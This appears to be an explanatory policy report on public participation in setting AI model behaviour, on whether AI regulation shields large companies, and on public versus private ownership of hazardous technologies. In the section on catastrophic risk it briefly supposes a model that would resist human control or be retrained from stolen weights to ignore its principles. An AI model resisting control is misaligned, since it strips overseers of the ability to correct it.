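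## Does public participation change how AI systems behave?

The audits that reduced bias in face analysis came after companies had released their software. Public participation could work earlier, by letting people who are neither developers nor officials help decide how a model should behave. Several AI companies have tried this since 2023. In experiments it has changed models' responses, and one model trained on the public's principles was less biased than a comparable one. The effect on models in public use has been much smaller, and nobody has measured an effect on catastrophic risk.

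### Why more voices might help

People outside a company may notice harms that its staff miss. A developer who has never used a screen reader might not think about whether a blind person can follow a chatbot's answers.

Wider participation can also change what a model learns, because developers usually train it partly on people's judgements of its answers. If most of those people are young Americans, the model will learn to give the answers that young Americans prefer.

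There is also a statistical argument from the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, which concerns a group voting on a question with one right and one wrong answer. If the voters decide independently and each is right more than half the time, a larger group is more likely to get the answer right. For example, if 101 people vote on whether a chatbot's advice about a medicine is dangerous, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

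But if each person has only a 40% chance of being right, perhaps because a popular website has the facts wrong, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, far less often than one person chosen at random. Shared mistakes can also limit the majority's accuracy when people are usually right. Suppose that in one case in five everyone trusts the same misleading source and gets the answer wrong, and that otherwise each person independently has a 75% chance of being right. Each person is right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 80% of the time, even with a million voters.

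Many choices about AI don't have a right answer. People who vote on whether a chatbot should write erotica are mostly saying what they want. The vote may be a fair way to decide, but the theorem gives no reason to think the result is correct.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic trained its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. Its staff wrote a list of principles, the constitution. A model produced two answers to the same prompt, an AI system picked the one that better fitted a principle, and training made similar answers more likely. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried the same method with principles from the public.

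The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't balance the sample by race, and they left out people who weren't familiar with generative AI. The participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. To start the discussion, the researchers supplied 21 statements, such as one that the AI should not say racist or sexist things. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training couldn't fulfil, which left 275 statements.

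To keep a majority from dictating the constitution, the researchers used software to sort participants into two groups whose members tended to vote alike, one almost twice as large as the other. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one would have the backing of about 72% of all participants, but it would score only 0.285 (0.95 × 0.30), far below the cutoff of 0.723. A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support to pass.

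The researchers kept enough statements to cover 95 ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They merged overlapping statements and rewrote them all as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on the needs of people with disabilities.

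Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language questions | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

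The bias test uses questions that don't contain enough information to answer. For example, a question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which of them is bad with computers. A model that names the old man is relying on a stereotype. The gap in bias between the two models was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on it.

On harmful answers, one model scored 22 points and the other 0, which means raters would prefer the first about 53% of the time. This gap was barely statistically significant, and the paper labels the scale "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it isn't clear which model did better.

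This is good evidence that a model's constitution affects its behaviour. It is weaker evidence that public involvement made the difference, because Huang and colleagues compared only one public constitution with one company constitution. If Anthropic's staff had written the same principles about impartiality and disability, the model would presumably have been just as unbiased, but they hadn't, which is a point in favour of asking the public.

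Huang and colleagues also did not directly measure whether the models followed their principles. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such models follow any specific principle.

### From experiments to products

In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. This was a small but real change to a commercial product. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that big AI companies have explored democratic ways of shaping their models but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

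The largest later effort is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, and explained their choices. They didn't read the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec.

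The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate how well the Spec reflects the public's views, because the model had already been trained on human preferences before it was given the Spec. The participants and the model disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposals, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, describes three of the outcomes:

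- OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns.
- Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI refused, because of the risk of large-scale political targeting.
- A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed it until it had better safeguards.

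In the second case, the public asked for less caution than OpenAI thought was safe. OpenAI was probably right to refuse, because participants had judged each answer separately. A single persuasive message may be harmless, but millions of them, each written for one voter, could distort an election.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) published about 15,000 criteria that the participants had written or rated for 986 prompts. One prompt came from an imaginary manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted to avoid hiring them without getting sued. According to the shortened list of criteria for that prompt, the model should warn him about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, point out the business advantages of women in leadership and not encourage men-only job adverts.

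To test whether the criteria captured what people wanted, OpenAI showed new answers to 982 people. The criteria correctly predicted a given person's preference a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They predicted the group's average ranking better, getting about three-quarters of the comparisons right. They are therefore more useful for finding where a model departs from average opinion than for predicting what one person wants. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shortened lists often reflect the dominant views among participants.

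According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company is still investing in this kind of public feedback. OpenAI hasn't shown that the 2025 changes made its models less biased.

### Which answers people can choose from

Developers could also recruit a wider range of people to rate answers during training, but this works only if the answers differ in ways that matter to the raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the answers are secular, a rater who would prefer a religious one can't express that preference.

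The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers that reflected different values, such as religious tradition or individual freedom. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models. In English, the models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences, because nearly all the answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression.

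When Zhang and colleagues collected four answers from the same model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time. This rose to 60% when they told a model to write four answers that represented diverse values. They used this second method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

Most of the world is still missing from such data. *PLURAL* (2026) criticises PRISM, an earlier multi-country dataset, for leaning heavily toward Western countries. *PLURAL* covers far more countries by generating artificial preferences from an international survey of values. This may help a model represent people in those countries, but they haven't taken part by judging a chatbot's answers.

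*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the choice of raters changes how a model behaves. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender, then trained seven small models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on white participants' ratings scored almost 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' ratings.

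These scores don't establish that white raters produce better models. Another AI model assigned them, and the researchers had checked that model against experts. Black participants had rated the same answers as more emotionally aware than white participants did, so they might also have scored the finished models differently.

Ali and colleagues found that how they combined ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Raters disagreed about 85% of the answers. Training models on every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 points when they used only the majority's view. Using only answers on which everyone agreed reduced it by just 4 points, probably in part because so few answers were left. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, which suggests that the minority's ratings did more than add data. A developer can therefore recruit a diverse group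 of raters but lose much of the benefit by taking a majority vote.

### Assemblies and AI representatives

Governments have started to consult people about AI too. In May 2026 California opened Engaged California, its online programme for public input, to everyone in the state for a consultation on AI. According to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work*, the questionnaire on jobs closed on 2 July and small-group discussions followed. Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate* describes a plan to bring together a smaller, representative group of residents for these discussions.

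California published its report on residents' AI priorities in October. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the ideas with the strongest support were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. One participant suggested testing models for bias before release. The report is meant to guide state policy, so any effect on models would have to come through new laws.

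Few people have time for many such discussions. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could take part in their place. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four priorities for AI safety, such as different ways of protecting privacy. Each person tried three methods: debating with AI agents, sending an agent to debate for them after a short interview, and giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone.

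People rated taking part in the debate themselves 7.6 out of 10 on average, sending an agent 6.9 and using the single system 6.1. Agents could therefore be a reasonable substitute when people can't attend. However, the "direct" debate included no other humans, and the study measured satisfaction and perceived fairness but did not test whether the budgets would make AI safer.

Agents could also create a new kind of inequality. In 5,947 debates with simulated people, agents had more influence on the budget if they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Influence also depended on the underlying model, and agents based on Claude had the most. Someone who knew this, or who could pay for a better model, might get more than a fair share of the budget. About 80% of the human participants were at least moderately worried about such manipulation.

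### Power, reach and minorities

Critics call consultation "participation-washing" when it makes an organisation look democratic but leaves the organisation with all the power. OpenAI's project is open to this criticism, since the company chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided what to change. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients could also only give advice, and the city overruled it.

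Organisations sometimes have good reasons to reject public recommendations, as OpenAI did on targeted political content, and advice can improve a product even if it isn't binding. But outsiders can't distinguish a good reason from an excuse unless the organisation explains its refusals. OpenAI explained some of its refusals. A California bill, AB 2103, would require the state to report each year on what happened to the previous year's recommendations, according to an analysis for the state legislature.

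Even if a company accepted every proposal, the public would influence only part of a model's behaviour. People can easily agree that a model should be helpful and harmless, but Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between such principles. CoVal's criteria for specific prompts are more precise, but its 986 prompts cover only a tiny part of what people ask. None of these projects let the public decide whether to train a model, when to release it or whether an employer may use it to screen job applicants.

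Samples are another weakness. OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English, and Anthropic's had to know something about generative AI. Better sampling would help, but even a representative sample of 1,000 people would include only about ten from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Developers who want to reduce bias against such a group should probably consult it separately.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, objects that a collective constitution is a kind of majority rule over people who disagree. Huang and colleagues' scoring method partly answers this objection, because it let the smaller opinion group block a statement. But it protects a minority only when its members are concentrated in one opinion group. If wheelchair users make up 2% of each group and all of them oppose a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores 0.98 × 0.98,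 or 0.96, and passes easily.

Developers could offer several versions of a model with different values, an idea OpenAI mentions for future work. This would suit a religious user who wants a different reply about grief, but it wouldn't help a job applicant, because the employer chooses the model.

### Catastrophic risk and the public's preferred level of caution

None of these experiments measured an effect on catastrophic risk. Anthropic's raters tried to get harmful answers out of the two models, but Huang and colleagues didn't test whether the models could help someone make a pathogen or would resist human control. A constitution might not prevent either, because a principle against injuring people is useful only if the model follows it, and anyone who stole the weights could train the model to ignore it.

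Participation might do more to reduce catastrophic risk if the public helped decide which models companies may build and release. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance.

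Such an assembly would have better incentives than a company or a national government, because its members would get none of the profit and would come from all the countries that a disaster could harm.

A bigger problem would be that most people know little about how likely a frontier model is to cause a catastrophe, and what they do know often comes from the same few companies and news outlets. Condorcet's theorem fails under these conditions. The assembly could leave the risk estimate to experts and decide only how much risk is acceptable. But if one expert put the risk at 0.01% and another at 5%, the choice of expert might matter more than the vote.

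Surveys can show whether people want more or less caution, which risks they care about and how their views differ by country or age. They are much worse at measuring how much caution people want. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast hasn't said whether they would accept a 1% or a 0.1% risk of disaster, or what they would give up to reduce the risk.

People agree more easily when they don't have to give anything up. In another experiment by Anthis and colleagues, agents representing simulated people wrote policies on swarms of AI agents, and they agreed so readily that every debate ended as early as possible. The researchers switched to budgets so that more money for one priority would mean less for another. Even those budgets don't show how much caution people want, because all the money went to some kind of safety.

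Preferences may also change once people have thought about a question. The human participants said how they would divide the budget themselves before and after each method. Their answers moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they debated and 13.9 when an agent debated for them. Some of that change may be noise, since people often answer the same question differently a second time.

A survey would be more informative if researchers asked people about a specific trade-off, such as whether they would wait an extra year for better cancer treatments if the delay cut the risk of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. Researchers could then ask again after people had heard from experts who disagreed about those numbers.

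## Does regulation protect large companies from competitors?

Government control of AI could strengthen the largest companies. Thierer, in his essay for the R Street Institute, predicts that AI companies would use government protection to keep competitors out. This could happen in three ways. A rule may cost every company about the same amount, which hurts small ones more. Large companies may lobby for rules that suit them. And officials may make special arrangements with the few companies they know best. There is fairly good evidence from outside AI that compliance costs keep small firms out. But these costs matter much less for frontier models, and large AI companies have mostly lobbied for weaker rules.

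### A fixed cost for a large firm and a small one

In a hypothetical example, a large software firm has revenue of $10 billion a year and a small one has $10 million. Both keep 15% as profit. A new rule requires legal advice, record-keeping and an outside audit, which cost $2 million a year whatever the firm's size. The large firm's profit falls by about 0.1%. The small firm goes from a profit of $1.5 million to a loss of $0.5 million, so it closes or sells itself to a competitor. If the rule instead cost each firm 1% of its revenue, both would lose about 7% of their profit and neither would gain an advantage.

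The large firm might want the rule even if the rule made nobody safer. If the rule closed 40 small firms and the large one took over a quarter of their sales, its revenue would rise by $100 million and its profit by $15 million, while the rule costs it $2 million.

Fixed costs also stop firms from starting. Suppose 20 founders are each considering a product that costs $1 million to build and has a one in ten chance of earning $15 million. Each expects to gain $0.5 million on average, so they all go ahead, and about two succeed. If a rule adds $0.8 million in costs before launch, each founder instead expects to lose $0.3 million, so none of them starts. The public loses about two successful products without ever learning which ones they would have been.

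### What happened after Europe's data-protection law

The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that limits how firms collect, share and use personal data. It took effect on 25 May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue.

Most websites rely on outside suppliers for services such as advertising and counting visitors. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded the suppliers used by more than 27,000 popular websites. They used software to visit each site as if from France, once just before the GDPR's enforcement deadline in May 2018 and 13 times between then and December. Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites mostly kept the large suppliers. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one of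 the two, it kept Google 98.9% of the time.

To measure concentration, economists square each company's percentage share of a market and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and 100 equal companies score 100. The score for these suppliers rose by 17%, from 146 to 171, which is like going from 68 equal suppliers to 58. Google and Facebook account for the whole increase, and concentration among the other suppliers fell by 6%.

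By the end of 2018, concentration was back to its starting level, except in advertising, where it was still 6% higher. The effect may have been temporary, or sites may have relaxed because regulators issued no fines in this industry until late 2020. The law affected websites all over the world, so Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group and put more trust in the short-run results. About three-quarters of the initial drop in suppliers came within days of the deadline, and it is hard to think of a cause other than the law.

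*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect. This probably did little harm by itself, because those apps had only about 3% of the market. But the number of new apps also fell, by 47%, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. The law therefore seems to have deterred future successes almost as much as failures, as in the example of the 20 founders, which suggests that developers could not tell in advance which apps would fail.

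Janßen and colleagues estimate that GDPR would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third, not counting any gain in privacy. The privacy gain may have been small. The share of new apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a phone's location, fell from about 50% to 44%, partly because of an earlier trend. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large effect on how widely apps in Britain used third-party trackers.

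This study also lacks a comparison group. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did between 38% and 50% of apps by developers in six other countries, including Japan and India. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the law affected apps everywhere, but something else could have driven apps out. Other evidence supports their view. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions were almost twice as likely to disappear within a quarter, and new apps became about equally scarce in Apple's store. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The law probably caused much of the decline, though perhaps not all of it.

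### What carries over to AI

Companies that buy AI will probably be cautious in the same way as the websites. An employer who fears a fine may buy hiring software from a famous company, even if a small competitor's software is less biased. A law against bias could then reduce the sales of the fairest product. Regulators could make this less likely by publishing test results for every supplier, as NIST does for face recognition.

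The results for apps probably also apply to small firms that build products on other companies' models. Such products are cheap to make, nobody knows which will succeed, and legal costs can be a large part of the budget.

Frontier AI developers are in a different position from the app developers affected by GDPR. If a safety law cost xAI $10 million, that would be 0.14% of the price of its Colossus supercomputer, and a newcomer who could afford such a machine could also afford to comply. GDPR also reduced app developers' income from personal data, whereas testing whether a model can help design a pathogen does not affect a company's ordinary sales unless the model fails.

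Some of GDPR's costs may also have come from websites not knowing how strictly regulators would enforce it. AI laws could easily create similar uncertainty. A small firm can't afford to prepare for several possible versions of a rule, and the delay to the EU's technical standards means it won't know what is required until later.

### Compliance costs and size thresholds

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop would need another €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, which together are 5 to 9% of the development cost. A study for the Commission estimated that a new quality-management system would cost much more, at €193,000 to €330,000 to set up plus about €71,000 a year. For a firm with €10 million in annual revenue, the set-up alone would cost 2 to 3% of that revenue. A company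 that already had such a system, as makers of medical devices usually do, would pay much less.

These estimates are forecasts based on the original proposal, which lawmakers later changed. The EU has postponed the rules for hiring software, so nobody can yet compare the estimates with actual costs.

Lawmakers can protect newcomers by exempting small firms. In the example of the 20 founders, suppose a firm had to pay the $0.8 million only after its product succeeded. The expected cost would be $0.08 million instead of $0.8 million, so all 20 would start. The $500 million revenue thresholds in California's and New York's laws work roughly like this. For a firm above the threshold, even a $10 million compliance bill is no more than 2% of revenue. The EU's threshold for the most powerful models is based on the amount of computing used to train them, not on revenue, so a small company that trains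 a very large model has to comply.

Revenue is a reasonable threshold for rules against bias, since a firm with few customers usually affects few people. It works less well for rules against catastrophe, because a start-up with billions from investors and no sales could train a model as dangerous as Google's and escape most of the duties in both states. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover that start-up and still exempt most small firms, but someone would have to test the model first.

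### What companies lobby for

Large companies occasionally lobby for strict rules, as one would expect if they wanted regulation to protect them from competitors, but they more often lobby for weak ones. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in early 2024, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They defined regulatory capture as any result of industry influence that is against the public interest, so a rule that is too weak can count. Most of the experts feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant in a business with "billion-dollar training runs".

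One former congressional staffer said that a large company may also want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. The experts also described lobbying to raise the EU's computing threshold and widen its exemption for open-source models. Two of them mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. A newcomer trying to escape the rules is nearly the opposite of what Stigler's theory predicts.

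Wei and colleagues' interviews show what informed outsiders believed, since none of the participants worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of these experts didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, instead read 100 news articles about the EU's negotiations over the AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 examples of what they consider patterns of capture. The most common kind involved claims like "regulation stifles innovation". This fits the interviews, but the count is weak evidence of capture, because journalists who cover a negotiation will quote opponents of the law, and some of those opponents may be right.

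Incumbents outside the AI industry might also benefit from regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, health care providers and many others. These groups could press a regulator to keep AI out of their work, and would probably describe this as a safety measure.

### Money for and against rules

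AI companies are spending more on lobbying. According to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly double its earlier level, and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any large technology company.

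Election spending is far larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI developers and a few wealthy individuals before the November 2026 midterm elections. The money went to non-profits that don't disclose their donors and to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates.

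*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive gave Public First $1 million, and that the company has given millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money isn't spent on elections.

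Incumbents are therefore on both sides, which is hard to explain if regulation mainly protects them. Even if Anthropic wanted rules that hurt its competitors, the state laws wouldn't suit that purpose well, because their main duties fall on companies like Anthropic. A rule against publishing model weights would deserve more suspicion. It could reduce catastrophic risk, but it would also remove free competitors to the models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

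The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the side that wanted weaker rules gained little.

In the general election, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. The networks mostly avoided close races, and Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) concludes that most of the crypto and AI industries' money in competitive races backed losers. This doesn't prove that the money was useless, because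 Republicans did badly in general and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports widespread anger about data centres.

Campaign money might also influence AI policy in a way that election results don't show. A politician who fears an $8 million campaign might drop an AI bill without any group spending money against her. Researchers could look for this effect by checking whether state legislators sponsored fewer AI bills after the attack on Bores.

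### Special arrangements with the government

A private arrangement, unlike a general rule, can favour whoever has the best access to officials. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes how, in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model only to organisations that the US government had approved. The limits cost both companies sales, but a system of case-by-case approval could still favour them over newcomers. For example, if an experienced company got approval in two months and an unknown one in eight, and models went out of date after six months, the newcomer's model would be obsolete before it reached the market.

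Approved customers gain an advantage too. If a bank gets a powerful cybersecurity model months before its competitors, it can fix its software first, while a small bank outside the programme remains vulnerable to attack.

Government ownership of shares in AI companies would give officials another reason to favour incumbents. If the government accepted the 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly offered, it would lose money whenever a newcomer took OpenAI's customers. Little data exists on any of these effects, because the arrangements are recent and partly secret. Published criteria, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal would make favouritism harder in any approval system.

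### Concentration before regulation

A few companies owned most of the world's AI compute before the EU's and California's rules for frontier models took effect, so the price of chips explains the industry's concentration much better than regulation does. Seven of the nine categories of web suppliers that Johnson and colleagues studied were also highly concentrated before GDPR.

Repealing AI laws would therefore do little to help a newcomer train a frontier model. Competition law might help more. An authority could block a large company from buying a promising start-up, or stop a cloud company that builds its own models from charging competing developers more for chips. But competition and safety authorities would have to coordinate. Britain's competition and privacy regulators acknowledged in 2021 that their aims can conflict, and promised to work together more closely.

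Governments can pay part of the fixed costs themselves. The AI Act provides for "regulatory sandboxes", supervised programmes in which small firms can test AI systems for free. If such a programme did most of the audit in the first example and cut the bill from $2 million to $200,000, the small firm would stay profitable. Public computing, such as the EU's AI factories, can also help newcomers adapt a model or build a product, but it rarely helps them train a frontier model.

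### Are fewer companies safer?

Even if regulation increases market concentration, that isn't necessarily bad for safety. *Measuring third party tracker power across web and mobile* (2018) describes a similar tradeoff in online tracking, where a new company makes the market less concentrated but also means that one more company can follow the same person. A new frontier AI developer likewise weakens the incumbents but adds one more possible source of a catastrophe.

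A regulator can also watch a few companies more closely than many. With 60 inspectors, it could assign 20 to each of three companies, but only two to each of 30. However, if hospitals, banks and the army all depend on one company's model, officials will hesitate to suspend it when inspectors find a problem.

Suppose that a regulator overseeing three companies detects 80% of serious violations but is willing to punish only a quarter of those it detects, while a regulator overseeing 30 companies detects 30% and punishes 90% of those. The first regulator punishes 20% of all serious violations and the second punishes 27%, so closer supervision has not made up for the three companies' power. If the first regulator punished half of the violations it detected, it would punish 40% of the total, and the concentrated market would be safer.

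Concentration may also make regulators less independent. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because most credible experts either have ties to the industry or would take a job in it after leaving government. If only three companies hire such experts, an official who angers one of them loses a third of her possible employers in the industry.

The best number of companies is probably different for bias than for catastrophic risk. If there are many suppliers of hiring software, a regulator can suspend a biased product without much disruption. For frontier models, a few closely supervised developers may be safer than many, as long as the regulator can stop any one of them without unacceptable disruption. Governments could make that easier by requiring hospitals and other essential services to be able to switch to another company's model.

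## Does public ownership make dangerous technologies safer?

No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so nobody can compare the disaster records of public and private AI developers. The closest substitutes are the records of other technologies that both states and companies have run and where one mistake can kill many people, such as nuclear power, aviation and research on germs.

These analogies can show how owners and regulators behave when safety is expensive or an accident is embarrassing, and people would probably behave in similar ways around AI. But they can't show how likely an AI catastrophe is or which technical precautions would prevent one, because thieves can copy an AI model but not a reactor, and engineers understand reactors far better than AI developers understand their models. The analogies also provide almost no evidence about bias.

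### Nuclear plants with more to gain from profit

From the late 1990s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs. The new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept any money they saved, so some policymakers feared that they would cut spending on safety.

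*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at the others over the same years. For example, if emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others, this method would attribute a fall of only 0.2 to the sales, because the other 0.3 would probably have happened anyway.

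In a summary of the research, Hausman (2014) lists four measures of safety: unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' radiation exposure. All four improved at the sold reactors, though the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The sold reactors improved even though they ran more, producing about 10% more electricity according to earlier research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram.

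Hausman thinks the new owners took more care because shutdowns cost them more. A finished reactor is cheap to run, so each day it is shut down costs its owner most of that day's revenue. In a hypothetical example, a reactor that produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day and earns $30 on each would lose $720,000 a day. Maintenance that cost $3 million would pay for itself if it prevented one five-day shutdown. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers lost less money from a shutdown.

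Researchers dispute the size of the improvement. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which wasn't statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). Even if Lei and Tsai are right, there is no sign that a stronger profit motive made everyday safety worse.

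However, this isn't a comparison of public and private ownership. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) explains that an American "public utility" is a company that provides a public service, and private investors may own it. Most of the sellers were private too. Results might also differ in other countries. Benson studied reactors around the world and found that opening electricity markets was associated with large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada, but small gains or none elsewhere.

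Everyday safety may also be a poor guide to the risk of a meltdown, which Hausman acknowledges nobody can measure directly. She adds that her explanation depends on a strong regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner might keep a faulty reactor running to avoid losing revenue. An owner who planned to close a plant soon might also skip repairs.

There is some evidence that regulatory scrutiny improves safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that US reactors that had longer reviews before getting an operating licence had fewer reportable safety events once they were running. This is surprising, since regulators presumably spend longest on the plants that worry them most. The link doesn't prove that the reviews prevented accidents. Regulators can use such reviews on both public and private plants.

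### When one government regulates another

Pollution records allow a more direct comparison of public and private owners. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the US Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. The comparison adjusts for differences such as size, local poverty and state.

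| Outcome | Public owners compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules in a given year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations by water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
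| A fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

Public owners did worse on every measure, but most of the gaps were modest. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke air pollution rules in a given year, and public ownership added about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included other facilities, such as factories, the difference in air violations was no longer statistically significant.

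The most relevant gap for AI is in monitoring violations, which happen when a utility takes too few water samples, analyses them improperly or reports problems late. Konisky and Teodoro consider these a better sign of management than health violations, because a well-run utility may commit health violations if its river is dirty. Regulators of frontier models would also depend heavily on the tests that developers run and report.

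Konisky and Teodoro's explanation is that public utilities have more trouble paying for compliance and may have less to fear from penalties. A private firm can often recover the cost of new equipment through its prices, while the manager of a public utility has to persuade politicians to raise rates or taxes. If a regulator fines a city's water utility $1 million, the people who drank the bad water end up paying the fine. The regulator also can't credibly threaten to close the utility, because the city needs water.

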